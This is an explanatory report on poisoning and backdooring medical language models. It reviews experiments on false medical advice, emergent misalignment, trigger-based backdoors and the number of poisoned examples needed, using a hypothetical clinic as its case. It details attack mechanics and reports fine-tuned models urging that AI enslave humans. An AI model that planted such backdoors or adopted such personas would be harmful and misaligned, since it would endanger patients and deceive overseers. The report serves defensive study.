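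Yang and colleagues fine-tuned each model once on clean answers and once on poisoned ones. The main comparison covered eight models: GPT-4o, GPT-4, Llama-3.3 70B, three sizes of Llama-2, Vicuna-13B and the medical model PMC-Llama 13B. At test time, the fine-tuned models received only the note and an ordinary question, so the experiment measured untriggered misinformation. These are the results for GPT-4o:

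| Recommendation | After clean fine-tuning | After poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccine | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| Dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| Ultrasound | 49.5% | 97.0% |
| CT scan | 75.0% | 92.0% |
| X-ray | 71.5% | 98.0% |
| MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% |

The first two differences are far too large to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the vaccine rate is 97% to 100% after clean training and 15% to 26% after poisoned training. The scan results are less clear evidence of harm, because the clean model already ordered a CT scan for three quarters of these very ill patients.

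GPT-4o was the least affected of the eight models on both vaccines and drugs. The other poisoned models recommended the vaccine in 1.5% to 13% of cases and the dangerous combination in 74% to 95%. Llama-3.3 70B had the worst result for drugs although it is newer than the Llama-2 models, so newer models are not necessarily safer.

Clean fine-tuning could change a model's advice just as much. Llama-2 70B originally recommended the vaccine to only 8% of patients, and training on clean answers raised this to 87%. The experiment shows that 1,000 answers to one repeated question can strongly influence a model, whether the answers are right or wrong.

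Yang and colleagues found that some of the manipulated advice was dangerous for the particular patient, such as ibuprofen for people with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers. The false answers came with plausible reasons, such as a risk that the vaccine would worsen an existing illness. Clean models also produced similar reasons when they advised against the vaccine, and for some patients those reasons may have been sound.

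When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to distinguish clean answers from malicious ones, its accuracy was below 1%. This figure is hard to interpret, since random guessing between two equally common labels would be right about half the time. It may mean that GPT-4 flagged almost none of the malicious answers. In any case, Larkfield couldn't rely on a general-purpose model of that generation to check its fine-tuning set in place of a doctor.

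### How the effect grew with the poison share, and what the reviewers said

The models behind the main results were apparently trained only on poisoned answers. Yang and colleagues also trained models on different mixes of clean and poisoned answers, and found that every harmful recommendation became more common as the share of poisoned answers rose. The effect levelled off once about 75% of the examples were poisoned for CT scans and X-rays, but kept growing for vaccines and ultrasound. The GPT models were generally more resistant than the Llama-2 models.

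These shares are far above the 0.5% that fifty false answers would make up in Larkfield's dataset, but the figures aren't directly comparable. Within each task, all of Yang and colleagues' examples asked the same question about different patients, so the clean answers contradicted the poisoned ones. Larkfield's fifty false answers could be the only ones in its dataset that mention simvastatin and clarithromycin together, in which case they would make up 100% of the relevant examples. The experiment doesn't show whether the outcome in a mixed dataset would depend on the share of relevant examples or the share of all examples.

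The reviews in Nature Communications' *Peer Review File* question how realistic the attack is. One reviewer asked for a less alarmist abstract because of the "somewhat artificial setting", and argued that a model poses no such risk unless someone has given it malicious instructions or maliciously fine-tuned it. Yang and colleagues replied that this underestimates the danger, because people may think they are using an ordinary off-the-shelf model when someone has already manipulated it.

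In an earlier round of review, another reviewer objected that the attacker would need to replace the whole training set or the model in use. The researchers replied that an attacker can fine-tune a model on their own machines and distribute the altered weights for others to adopt.

This answer is convincing for attacks through a supplier. Someone who publishes a poisoned model controls all of its fine-tuning data and can make every example false. It is much less convincing for attacks by an insider or a contractor who can add only a few answers to a dataset that Larkfield has otherwise filled with correct ones. The experiments with mixed data are closer to that case, but the reported effects are clearest when a large share of the data is poisoned.

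### False reasoning about fever

In *Silent Sabotage During Fine-Tuning*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested smaller shares of poisoned data and tried to separate the effects of wrong answers and wrong reasoning. Their main model was Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with about four billion weights. They trained LoRA adapters for it on multiple-choice questions from the Chinese part of MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, and chose fever as the target. Of the 3,426 test questions, 183 mentioned fever.

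Xie and colleagues first tried to overwrite facts. They took 125 questions about fever and either replaced the correct option with a random one or had another model change the diseases, symptoms or organs in the question so that, where possible, the original answer no longer fit. None of these examples included an explanation of the answer. The researchers mixed them with 2,000 correct examples on other subjects, so poisoned examples made up about 5.9% of the data. Accuracy on fever questions did not fall.

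In the second attempt, a language model wrote new questions about fever, each with a wrong answer and a short argument for it. One of these examples gave the wrong fever pattern for typhoid and explained it by the action of bacterial toxins. Xie and colleagues combined 125 of them with 1,300 correct examples on other subjects, which also had short explanations. This time the accuracy on fever questions dropped by 8.2 percentage points:

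| Fine-tuning data | Accuracy on fever | Accuracy on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 79.8% | 82.1% |
| 125 replaced answers without reasoning, 2,000 correct examples | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| 1,300 correct examples with short reasoning, no poison | 79.2% | 81.1% |
| 125 examples of false reasoning, 1,300 correct examples on other subjects | 71.6% | 78.9% |
| The same, but 200 of the 1,300 correct examples concern fever | 73.8% | 80.5% |
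| The same, but 400 of the 1,300 correct examples concern fever | 75.4% | 80.0% |
| 125 examples of false reasoning, 2,600 correct examples on other subjects | 78.7% | 80.8% |

Xie and colleagues attribute the failure of overwriting to how little each example covers. Changing an answer without adding reasoning affects only the link between one question and one option. The model learned an enormous number of other links about fever in pretraining, and few test questions are close enough to the poisoned one to be affected. A false explanation involves causes and mechanisms that many questions share, so the damage can spread. This fits the description of training above, in which an example changes other answers to the extent that they depend on the same weights.

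However, the two attacks differed in more than their reasoning. Their poisoned examples used different questions, and the poison share was 8.8% in the successful attack and 5.9% in the failed one. False reasoning also had almost no effect at a share of 4.6% (last row of the table). A cleaner test would use the same 125 questions and wrong answers with and without the explanations, alongside the same correct examples. Until someone runs that test, false reasoning is a likely but unproven cause of the difference.

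Correct examples on fever weakened the attack. They cover the same mechanisms and terms as the poisoned examples but train the model in the opposite direction, so the two largely offset each other. Correct examples on other subjects overlap less with the poisoned ones. Even with 400 correct examples on fever, accuracy was still about four points below the original model's. Accuracy also did not rise steadily with the number of correct examples, and was slightly lower with 50 than with none.

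This attack also depended on both the number and the share of poisoned examples, unlike some attacks that use hidden triggers. Halving the number of poisoned examples to 63 removed most of the effect, even when Xie and colleagues halved the correct examples as well. Doubling only the correct examples also removed most of it.

All these effects are small in absolute terms. A drop of 8.2 points on 183 questions means 15 more wrong answers, and Xie and colleagues give no error ranges. Moving the experiment to a different pair of graphics cards changed the original model's score on fever by 2.2 points, or four questions. The overall pattern is therefore more trustworthy than any single row of the table.

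A repeat of the experiment on inflammation, with 577 test questions, supports the pattern. Training on 250 poisoned examples lowered accuracy on inflammation from 87.0% to 80.6%, while accuracy on other subjects fell by 3.5 points. In a smaller model with 1.7 billion parameters, even 500 poisoned examples had no effect on accuracy on fever questions. Xie and colleagues suggest that this model had too little medical knowledge to damage, and that it still learned something useful about the exam from the poisoned dataset.

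Correct training data can do similar damage by accident. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the four-billion-weight model on 2,000 correct examples with longer explanations, accuracy on subjects other than fever fell from 80.2% to 72.7%. Training on new material had disrupted what the model had already learned, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. Larkfield's assistant could therefore get worse at medicine after an update even if the new data contained nothing false.

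### When bad medical advice changes other behaviour

In early 2025, researchers found that fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad output can also make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect they call emergent misalignment.

The first case involved computer code. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The researchers then asked the model a selected set of ordinary questions unrelated to programming, and about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave violent or illegal advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, while the newer GPT-4.1 gave them about half the time after the same training.

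Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intent behind the answers matters as well as their content. The 20% figure depends partly on the choice of questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate was 6% on a broader set of 48 questions that Betley's team had fixed in advance.

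Fine-tuning on bad medical advice also makes models misaligned. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 health questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each type of answer and tested them on 44 prompts. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted something illegal or unethical. Both kinds of wrong advice produced misaligned models, and correct advice didn't. Across the subject areas they tested, subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice.

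Some of this is to be expected, because 23% of the 44 prompts were about health, and a model trained to give bad health advice will do badly on those. The other prompts covered subjects such as making money quickly, political opinions and what the model would do as ruler of the world.

Betley and colleagues report that, in later work by others, models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports recommendations gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. Schreiber and Goldstein cite another experiment by Chua and colleagues on medical data, in which the rate was about 42% for a model with 32 billion weights and 0 to 9% for one with 8 billion.

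Wang and colleagues attribute the spread to characters that the model learned in pretraining. Novels, forums and satire contain many people who give harmful advice. When almost every training answer is wrong, training can lower the loss by making such a character more prominent, which is a simpler change than learning thousands of separate errors. The character's other habits then appear in answers about money or politics.

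To test this, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. One feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and its activity rose in all the misaligned models. Increasing that activity in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and decreasing it in the fine-tuned models reduced them. This is good evidence that the feature helps cause the behaviour, although several other features, including some linked to sarcasm, had similar effects.

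Later experiments confirmed the spillover in more models. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on reckless medical advice, and all 12 became more misaligned on a set of 240 unfinished sentences. Only two of 12 open models became consistently more misaligned after training on insecure code. The medical effect was stronger in larger models, with a correlation of 0.90. They warn that their test overlaps with the medical training because some of its sentences are about harm and human safety. Seven of the 12 got worse on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions that is further from the training data.

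Changing the pretraining data did not prevent the effect either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares four models pretrained on different data, including one given extra text intended to encourage good behaviour. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice.

Researchers disagree about whether stopping the training early would help. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models trained on insecure code usually learned the task before they became misaligned, so engineers could keep an earlier version. Betley and colleagues doubted that this would be enough, because task learning and misalignment overlapped in their experiments. Schreiber and Goldstein's results for medical advice support that doubt. Misalignment appeared when the models had learned on average only about 39% of the task, and no stopping point avoided it while keeping 90% of what they had learned. An organisation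 that doesn't know its data are poisoned would also have no reason to stop early.

### Whether spillover makes poisoning easier to notice

Spillover could reveal that a dataset is heavily poisoned. After each update, Larkfield could ask its assistant a few dozen questions about money, politics and personal conflicts, and compare the answers with the previous version's. This takes little effort and doesn't require knowing which medical claim is false. Making the errors subtle wouldn't help the attacker avoid detection, since subtly wrong advice caused at least as much misalignment as obviously wrong advice did in Wang and colleagues' tests.

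A small number of bad examples can misalign a model if nothing offsets them. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, used sets of 5,900 examples of bad advice about cars, careers or education. Training only on a random 5% of a set, or about 295 examples, caused roughly as much misalignment as training on all of it. If an attacker added 295 such examples to Larkfield's 10,000 mostly correct answers, the bad examples would make up only about 3% of the training data, and the correct answers might offset them.

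Correct data seem to suppress spillover. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and subtly wrong health advice in a set of 6,000 answers, mild misalignment appeared once 25% were wrong. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports negligible misalignment in two models, with 8 and 9 billion weights, trained on equal amounts of bad medical advice and ordinary chat. The models' small size may be part of the reason. The characters that Wang and colleagues describe suggest another possible reason. A model that adopted a harmful character throughout would do worse on all the correct examples, so training would be less likely to reinforce that character.

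An attacker who wants the assistant to repeat a single false claim would probably stay well below these levels. Xie and colleagues needed a poison share of only 8.8% even to target the whole subject of fever. None of these experiments measured the lowest share that causes spillover in a clinical assistant, but the results suggest that narrow poisoning can succeed without spillover.

The model's internal activity may give an earlier warning. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures, the feature linked to dubious characters was already more active when 5% of the health answers were wrong, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Larkfield could check for this because it has the weights of its open model, but a company that licenses a finished cloud model usually couldn't.

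A backdoor can also hide spillover. Betley and colleagues trained models that were misaligned only when the user's message contained a trigger, so ordinary test questions would not have revealed the misalignment.

Spillover can also fade before the narrow fault does. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and briefly trained it further on either secure code or correct health advice. Both nearly eliminated the misaligned answers, but the model trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Similarly, a later batch of correct answers on other subjects might stop Larkfield's assistant from giving sinister answers about politics but not from calling simvastatin and clarithromycin safe together.

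## Hidden triggers and the amount of poison needed

An attacker who wants Larkfield's assistant to say simvastatin and clarithromycin are safe to take together has to outweigh the correct statements about the two drugs in its training data. A backdoor largely avoids this problem because ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger, so the model sees no examples of the correct answer with the trigger present. In experiments, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a model trained on 260 billion tokens, while 2,000 false articles about vaccines among 100 billion tokens seem to have had a much milder effect.

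### How a model learns a backdoor

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), a paper on removing backdoors, defines the poisoned training set as the union of two sets of examples:

$$D = \{(x_i, y_i)\}_{i=1}^{N_c} \;\cup\; \{(g(x_j,t),\, y_j^*)\}_{j=1}^{N_p}$$

The first set contains $N_c$ clean examples, each pairing an input $x_i$ with the answer $y_i$ the model should give. The second contains $N_p$ poisoned examples, each pairing $g(x_j,t)$, an input with the trigger $t$ added, with the answer $y_j^*$ the attacker wants. Training uses the same loss for both sets.

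Suppose 50 of Larkfield's examples ask about the two drugs in a message containing the trigger, and the answers call the combination safe. Another 50 ask the same question without the trigger, and the answers warn against it. A model that ignores the trigger can at best give each answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69, on each example. A model that uses the trigger to tell the two groups apart can bring the loss close to zero. Training lowers the loss, so the model comes to depend on the trigger.

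The trigger doesn't have to be a word. In *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, Joe, Park and colleagues (2022) triggered the backdoor with missing measurements, which look normal in electronic health records.

### A backdoor in death predictions from hospital notes

Lyu, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *BadCLM*, planted backdoors in four clinical language models based on BERT, an older type of language model that classifies text instead of writing answers. The models used notes from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. The notes came from MIMIC-III, the database Yang and colleagues also used. The training set had 14,068 hospital visits, and the test set had 3,107, of which 359 ended in death.

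Lyu and colleagues made the poisoned examples by inserting a short, meaningless string of letters into real notes and changing the recorded outcome. They don't state how many notes they altered, so readers can't tell from the experiment how much poison is needed.

Lyu and colleagues also changed the training itself, adding a term to the loss that rewarded some of the model's attention heads for concentrating on the trigger. Attention heads determine how strongly the model draws on each of the other tokens when it processes a given token. Someone who can only edit hospital records couldn't make this change, so the attack is closer to a supplier distributing an altered model than to an insider adding false notes.

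| Model | AUC, clean model | AUC, backdoored model without the trigger | Attack success with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.77 | 0.76 | 88% |
| BioRoberta | 0.83 | 0.86 | 91% |
| BioBERT | 0.76 | 0.75 | 90% |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.79 | 0.79 | 91% |

AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The backdoor hardly changed the AUC, so a hospital that tested these models on ordinary notes would have had no reason to suspect them.

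In one test, Lyu and colleagues trained ClinicalBERT to predict death for survivors whose notes contained a trigger, and it did so 90.3% of the time. The paper doesn't report how often the backdoored models made the same predictions without the trigger, but its other figures show that the trigger had a large effect. ClinicalBERT's accuracy on ordinary notes was 89.1%. If that covers the whole test set, the model made about 339 errors, so without the trigger it can have wrongly predicted death for at most about 12% of the 2,748 survivors.

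The evidence for the opposite attack is weaker. This attack was meant to make the model predict survival for patients who died, which is the more dangerous error because it could delay treatment. The success rate was again 90.3%, and accuracy on ordinary notes was 89.5%. But a model that predicted survival for everyone would be 88.4% accurate, because so few patients died. The backdoored model may therefore have missed most of the deaths even without the trigger, in which case much of the 90.3% success rate would come from ordinary errors.

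*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025), a dissertation that includes the hospital experiment, reports that the trigger in such models draws attention away from the words that would normally determine the prediction. Lyu also tested simpler attacks on BERT, using a task that classifies text as positive or negative. With 1% of the examples poisoned, inserting a trigger word and changing the label worked 99.9% of the time, without any change to the loss.

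When the attacker left all labels correct and added the same trigger only to texts that already had the desired label, the attack worked just 22% of the time. We would expect this from the slope $p_j - y_j$ in the previous section. If a text is obviously positive, the model already gives "positive" a high probability, so little error remains for the trigger to correct. A false label leaves a much larger error, so training teaches the model to rely on the trigger much more strongly. The attack also worked only 61% of the time when the trigger was a writing style instead of an inserted word, even with changed labels.

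### Gibberish after 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' long-held assumption that an attacker would need to control some percentage of a pretraining corpus, which would make large models hard to poison. Their experiments were the largest of their kind at the time. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

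They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each combination of model size and data amount, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They trained each version three times, which produced 72 models.

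Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to train a model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues had the models continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the output. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

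The attack failed in models of every size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded in all of them with 250, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the largest one, a share more than 20 times smaller.

The term "near-constant" fits whether the attack succeeded better than it fits how strong the attack was. In the results Anthropic published alongside the paper, 250 poisoned documents raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 or more in the others. With 500 documents, the increase was between roughly 355 and 460 for all four model sizes. The backdoor appeared rather suddenly. In the two largest models, the trigger had almost no effect until training had passed about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, which would explain why runs with only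 100 never succeeded. The smallest model needed about 150 to 250 documents.

Two effects may have cancelled out. Larger models may learn from fewer examples, while the extra clean data may weaken the backdoor a little. The runs with half and double the data help separate these effects because only the amount of clean text changed. In the 600-million-weight model, the backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents in all three cases. Souly and colleagues didn't run this check on the two largest models.

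They tested a different behaviour on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights. The trigger made the model switch from English to German. They resumed its pretraining from the halfway point with poison shares between 0.1% and 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed.

The number 250 is specific to the gibberish experiment, however. In one test on Pythia, Souly and colleagues used a very low learning rate (the size of each training step) and batches made up entirely of poisoned examples. The attack became strong after four such batches, or about 4,100 examples, whether the model had already trained on 35,000 clean batches or 142,000. The count was constant here too, but many times higher than 250. Packing many poisoned examples into one batch also made each of them less effective. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model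 needs a certain number of separate training steps on the poison, and a batch produces only one step however many poisoned examples it contains.

### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is closer to Larkfield's situation. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B, an open model that normally refuses harmful requests, on datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Most of these were harmless questions and answers. The rest were harmful requests. Half of those were followed by a refusal, and the other half contained the trigger and were followed by a harmful answer.

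A hundredfold increase in the size of the dataset barely changed the success rate for a given number of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues summarised the results with an equation that a computer search had fitted to the data:

$$\text{ASR} = 0.86\; n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

ASR is the attack success rate, $n$ is the total number of examples, and $\beta$ is the number of poisoned ones. According to the equation, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other equations might fit about as well, so this one describes their experiment but does not reliably predict results for other models.

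The backdoor was also fairly precise. One of the Llama models, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all those without it. The model refused 93% of requests in which a similar-looking phrase replaced the trigger. Other backdoors are less precise. In Lyu's dissertation, a group of backdoored classifiers correctly classified 97% of ordinary texts, 20% of texts with part of the trigger, and 2% of texts with all of it. A patient could set off a backdoor like that by accident, and a tester might find it without guessing the whole trigger.

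Souly and colleagues repeated the work on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the model switch to German more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate mattered more than the amount of clean data. In the 1,000-example dataset, raising the learning rate sixteenfold reduced the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

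If these results carried over to Larkfield, fifty poisoned answers among its 10,000 examples could be enough for a backdoor, and enlarging the dataset to a million correct answers would give little protection. But Souly and colleagues tested only these behaviours:

| Behaviour after the trigger | Stage of training | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Pretraining from scratch | Four sizes, 600 million to 13 billion weights |
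| Switching from English to German | Resumed pretraining, fine-tuning | Pythia 6.9B, GPT-3.5-turbo |
| Complying with harmful requests | Fine-tuning | Llama-3.1 8B, GPT-3.5-turbo |

None of the experiments planted a false medical claim, with or without a trigger, or tested whether a model could learn to insert security flaws into code or take harmful actions as an agent. Gibberish and German are easy to measure, but they are simple changes that apply to any input. To falsely call one pair of drugs safe, a model has to recognise the subject, contradict what it has learned about it and otherwise write a normal answer. Anthropic describes the pretraining backdoors as "low-stakes behaviors" and says it is unclear whether more complex ones, or models beyond 13 billion weights, would follow the same pattern.

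Some earlier work came closer to a medical attack. Souly and colleagues cite an experiment by Wan and colleagues in which 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples made the T5 model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. An attacker might use a similar method to make a model describe a brand of drug unfavorably. Making it give a convincing false answer about a drug interaction is still a very different task.

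The pretraining experiments also measured each backdoor before the model was trained to act as an assistant, and later training can weaken a backdoor considerably.

### Vaccine misinformation in The Pile

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a large public dataset for training language models. They replaced a small part of its text with medical misinformation that a language model had written. The attack was meant to make models trained on the data produce misinformation without a hidden trigger.

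Alber and colleagues found that replacing 0.001% of the training tokens was enough to make the models more harmful. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the open tests that developers routinely use for medical models. Alber and colleagues also proposed screening answers against a knowledge graph.

In *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, an article for the technology site Futurism, Tangermann quotes Alber and colleagues' main result, that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation "led to a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content". The misinformation consisted of 2,000 articles, or about 500 tokens each, and cost US$5 to generate.

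The 4.8% could be a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. If 20% of the clean model's answers were harmful, a relative increase of 4.8% would raise this to 21.0%, or about 10 more harmful answers in every 1,000, while an increase of 4.8 percentage points would raise it to 24.8%, or 48 more. Neither the quoted sentence nor the paper's abstract gives the clean model's rate. NYU Langone, the medical centre where the lead researchers work, writes only of a "significantly greater risk of medical harm".

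The effect is modest on either reading and does not justify the Futurism headline's claim that the "whole thing" becomes compromised. NYU Langone's summary could also mislead, because it describes GPT-4 and Llama 2 as targets of the misinformation. The abstract describes a simulated attack on a training dataset, which is not evidence that anyone poisoned those two products.

The amounts of poison were not very different from those in Souly and colleagues' largest model:

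| | Souly and colleagues | Alber and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents | 250 | 2,000 |
| Poisoned tokens | About 420,000 | 1 million |
| All training tokens | 260 billion | 100 billion |
| Poison share | 0.00016% | 0.001% |
| Trigger | Yes | No |
| Result | Gibberish after the trigger | "4.8 percent increase" in harmful content |

Alber and colleagues used more poison by every measure in the table. The results can't be compared directly, because one study measured the rise in perplexity and the other the rise in harmful answers, and the models also differed. Still, Alber and colleagues' attack shifted the output only slightly, while the other attack made it collapse whenever the trigger appeared. The most likely reason is the difference in how much clean text contradicted the poison.

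### Why the share matters for an untriggered claim

For a question with one false and one correct answer, the loss given by the formula in the previous section is lowest when $p$, the model's probability of giving the false answer, equals $q$, the share of the training answers that are false. If 2% of the training answers are false, a model trained to the lowest loss would therefore give the false answer 2% of the time. Doubling the number of both false and correct answers would not change this rate.

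The relevant share is that of the text on the particular question, which can be very different from the share of the whole corpus. Suppose that an attacker adds one million tokens of misinformation about a single subject to a corpus of 100 billion tokens. This makes up 0.001% of the corpus whatever the subject is, but the share of the text on that subject depends on how much correct text there already is:

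| Subject | Correct text on the subject | Poison share of the corpus | Poison share of the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| A major disease | 1 billion tokens | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| A common vaccine | 50 million tokens | 0.001% | 2% |
| An uncommon drug | 1 million tokens | 0.001% | 50% |
| A rare drug | 100,000 tokens | 0.001% | 91% |

The amounts of correct text are made up for illustration, but real corpora vary in the same way. In Dolma, the pretraining corpus described earlier, about 330 documents support magnet therapy for arthritis, or 66% of the documents on the subject. An attacker who added 250 more would raise that share to about 77%. Adding 250 documents that link vaccines to autism would raise their share only from 31.0% to 31.1%.

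This would explain why the vaccine misinformation in The Pile had a modest effect, since much medical text is about vaccines. The explanation is untested because the available summaries do not include the share of The Pile that concerns vaccines. It also implies that the same million tokens could do far more damage if they were about a rare drug. The fine-tuning experiments without triggers are consistent with this explanation. In Yang and colleagues' tests, harmful advice became more common as the share of poisoned data rose. When Xie and colleagues doubled the correct data, false reasoning about fever lost most of its effect.

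The calculation leaves out a lot. Real questions have many possible answers, and a model also draws on related subjects, so correct text about other antibiotics may protect against a false claim about clarithromycin. Some documents have more influence than others, and a claim in an article may not carry over to an answer in a chat. Training also normally stops before the loss reaches its minimum. Finally, how often a false answer appears depends on how the software selects tokens. If it always chooses the most probable answer, a false one with a probability of 45% never appears, and one with a probability of 55% appears every time.

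### Why the count matters for a backdoor

The same formula gives a different result when the input contains a rare trigger. Every training example with the trigger has the attacker's answer, so $q = 1$. The loss on these examples is $-\log p$, which is lowest at $p = 1$. The size of the clean corpus doesn't affect that minimum, because none of its text contains the trigger.

That settles what the model would learn with unlimited training on the poison. The number of poisoned examples determines how far it gets. Suppose that a model's probability of giving the false answer is

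$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b + ws)}}$$

where $s$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't, $b$ represents what the model has learned about the question without the trigger, and $w$ is a weight that represents the effect of the trigger. One training step changes $w$ by

$$\Delta w = \eta\, s\,(y - p)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $y$ is 1 if the example's answer is false and 0 if it is correct. For a clean example $s = 0$, so $w$ doesn't change at all. Only poisoned examples change it, and each of them increases it.

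Suppose that the model starts with $w = 0$ and a 1% probability of giving the false answer, and that $\eta = 0.2$. The probability of the false answer when the trigger is present then rises as follows:

| Poisoned examples | Probability of the false answer with the trigger |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 7% |
| 20 | 28% |
| 50 | 80% |
| 100 | 93% |

These figures are the same whether the dataset has 10,000 clean examples or 10 billion. Without the trigger, the probability stays at 1%.

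A model's confidence in the correct answer offers limited protection against a backdoor. If the model initially gives the attacker's answer a probability of 1%, it takes about 28 poisoned examples to raise that to 50%. If the initial probability is 0.01%, it takes about 51, which is less than twice as many for a starting probability 100 times lower.

Real models store the trigger's effect in weights that they also use for other text, rather than in a separate weight. Clean examples can therefore disturb it, and training on clean data after the last poisoned example may gradually weaken it. This may be why the equation for Llama still includes a slight dependence on dataset size. The learning rate in the example is also arbitrary, so the table can't be used to estimate how many poisoned examples an attacker would need in practice.

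The argument also depends on the trigger being rare. Suppose an attacker uses a brand name for clarithromycin as the trigger. If 150 of Larkfield's clean examples mention that brand together with simvastatin and warn against the combination, 50 poisoned examples make up only 25% of those with the trigger, so $q = 0.25$ and the share matters again. The attacker doesn't have to work to get a common trigger into patients' messages, but correct text can counteract it. Larkfield can make common triggers harder to plant by including correct examples with many brand names and phrasings, but it can't do this for a string of characters it has never seen.

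### Damage to a model's general quality

An attacker might also want to make a model worse at everything, and here the share of the whole corpus matters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a set fraction of the pretraining tokens and compared each model with a clean one of the same design. Their measure of damage, $\Delta$, was the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, and it approximately followed a power law:

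$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the poison share, and $C$ and $a$ are constants fitted to the results. A simple argument suggests that $a$ should be 2. Clean training ends at a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero, so the loss near it rises with the square of the distance the weights move. A small poison share moves the weights by a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$, so the damage should be proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. Cutting the poison share to a hundredth would then cut the damage to a ten-thousandth.

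The exponents that Halder and colleagues measured were not whole numbers and changed with the model's size and the length of training. To explain this, the researchers analysed a much simpler system, a form of linear regression in which rare, extreme examples carry a lot of the information. Capping the influence of extreme examples limits the damage from poison but also discards part of what the correct ones contribute. When the researchers balanced these two effects, the exponent was $2 - 2/h$ if data were plentiful and $h/(h+2)$ if the amount of data was proportional to the number of quantities to learn. Here $h$ describes how quickly extreme values become rarer. With $h = 4$, the exponents are 1.5 and 0.67, so cutting the poison share to a hundredth would cut the damage by a factor of 1,000 if data were plentiful, but only about 22 in the second case.

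Halder and colleagues link this system to real language models through a hypothesis about how those models train. They used larger shares of poisoned data than backdoor studies do because they wanted to measure overall damage. The small shares that are enough to create a backdoor may hardly change a model's general quality. One of Souly and colleagues' backdoored Pythia models scored within one percentage point of the original on eight standard tests.

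## False content that returns through ratings, notes and conversations

If Larkfield's assistant wrongly tells a patient that simvastatin and clarithromycin are safe together, the update loop can return that answer to the training data through the patient's thumbs-up, or through a signed reply, clinical note or saved conversation that contains it.

A user's thumbs-up can only reinforce something the model already writes at least occasionally, because the rating contains no text. The next version of the model can also learn a false claim written in a note, even if no patient ever saw it.

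### What one user can teach a model by rating its answers

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested how much damage an ordinary user could do through ratings. The attacker can write prompts and rate the replies up or down, but can't write the replies, see the training data or change the code. Developers have had reasons to consider this harmless, since other people's ratings should dilute one user's, and researchers often describe preference tuning as changing a model's tone and style, not its knowledge.

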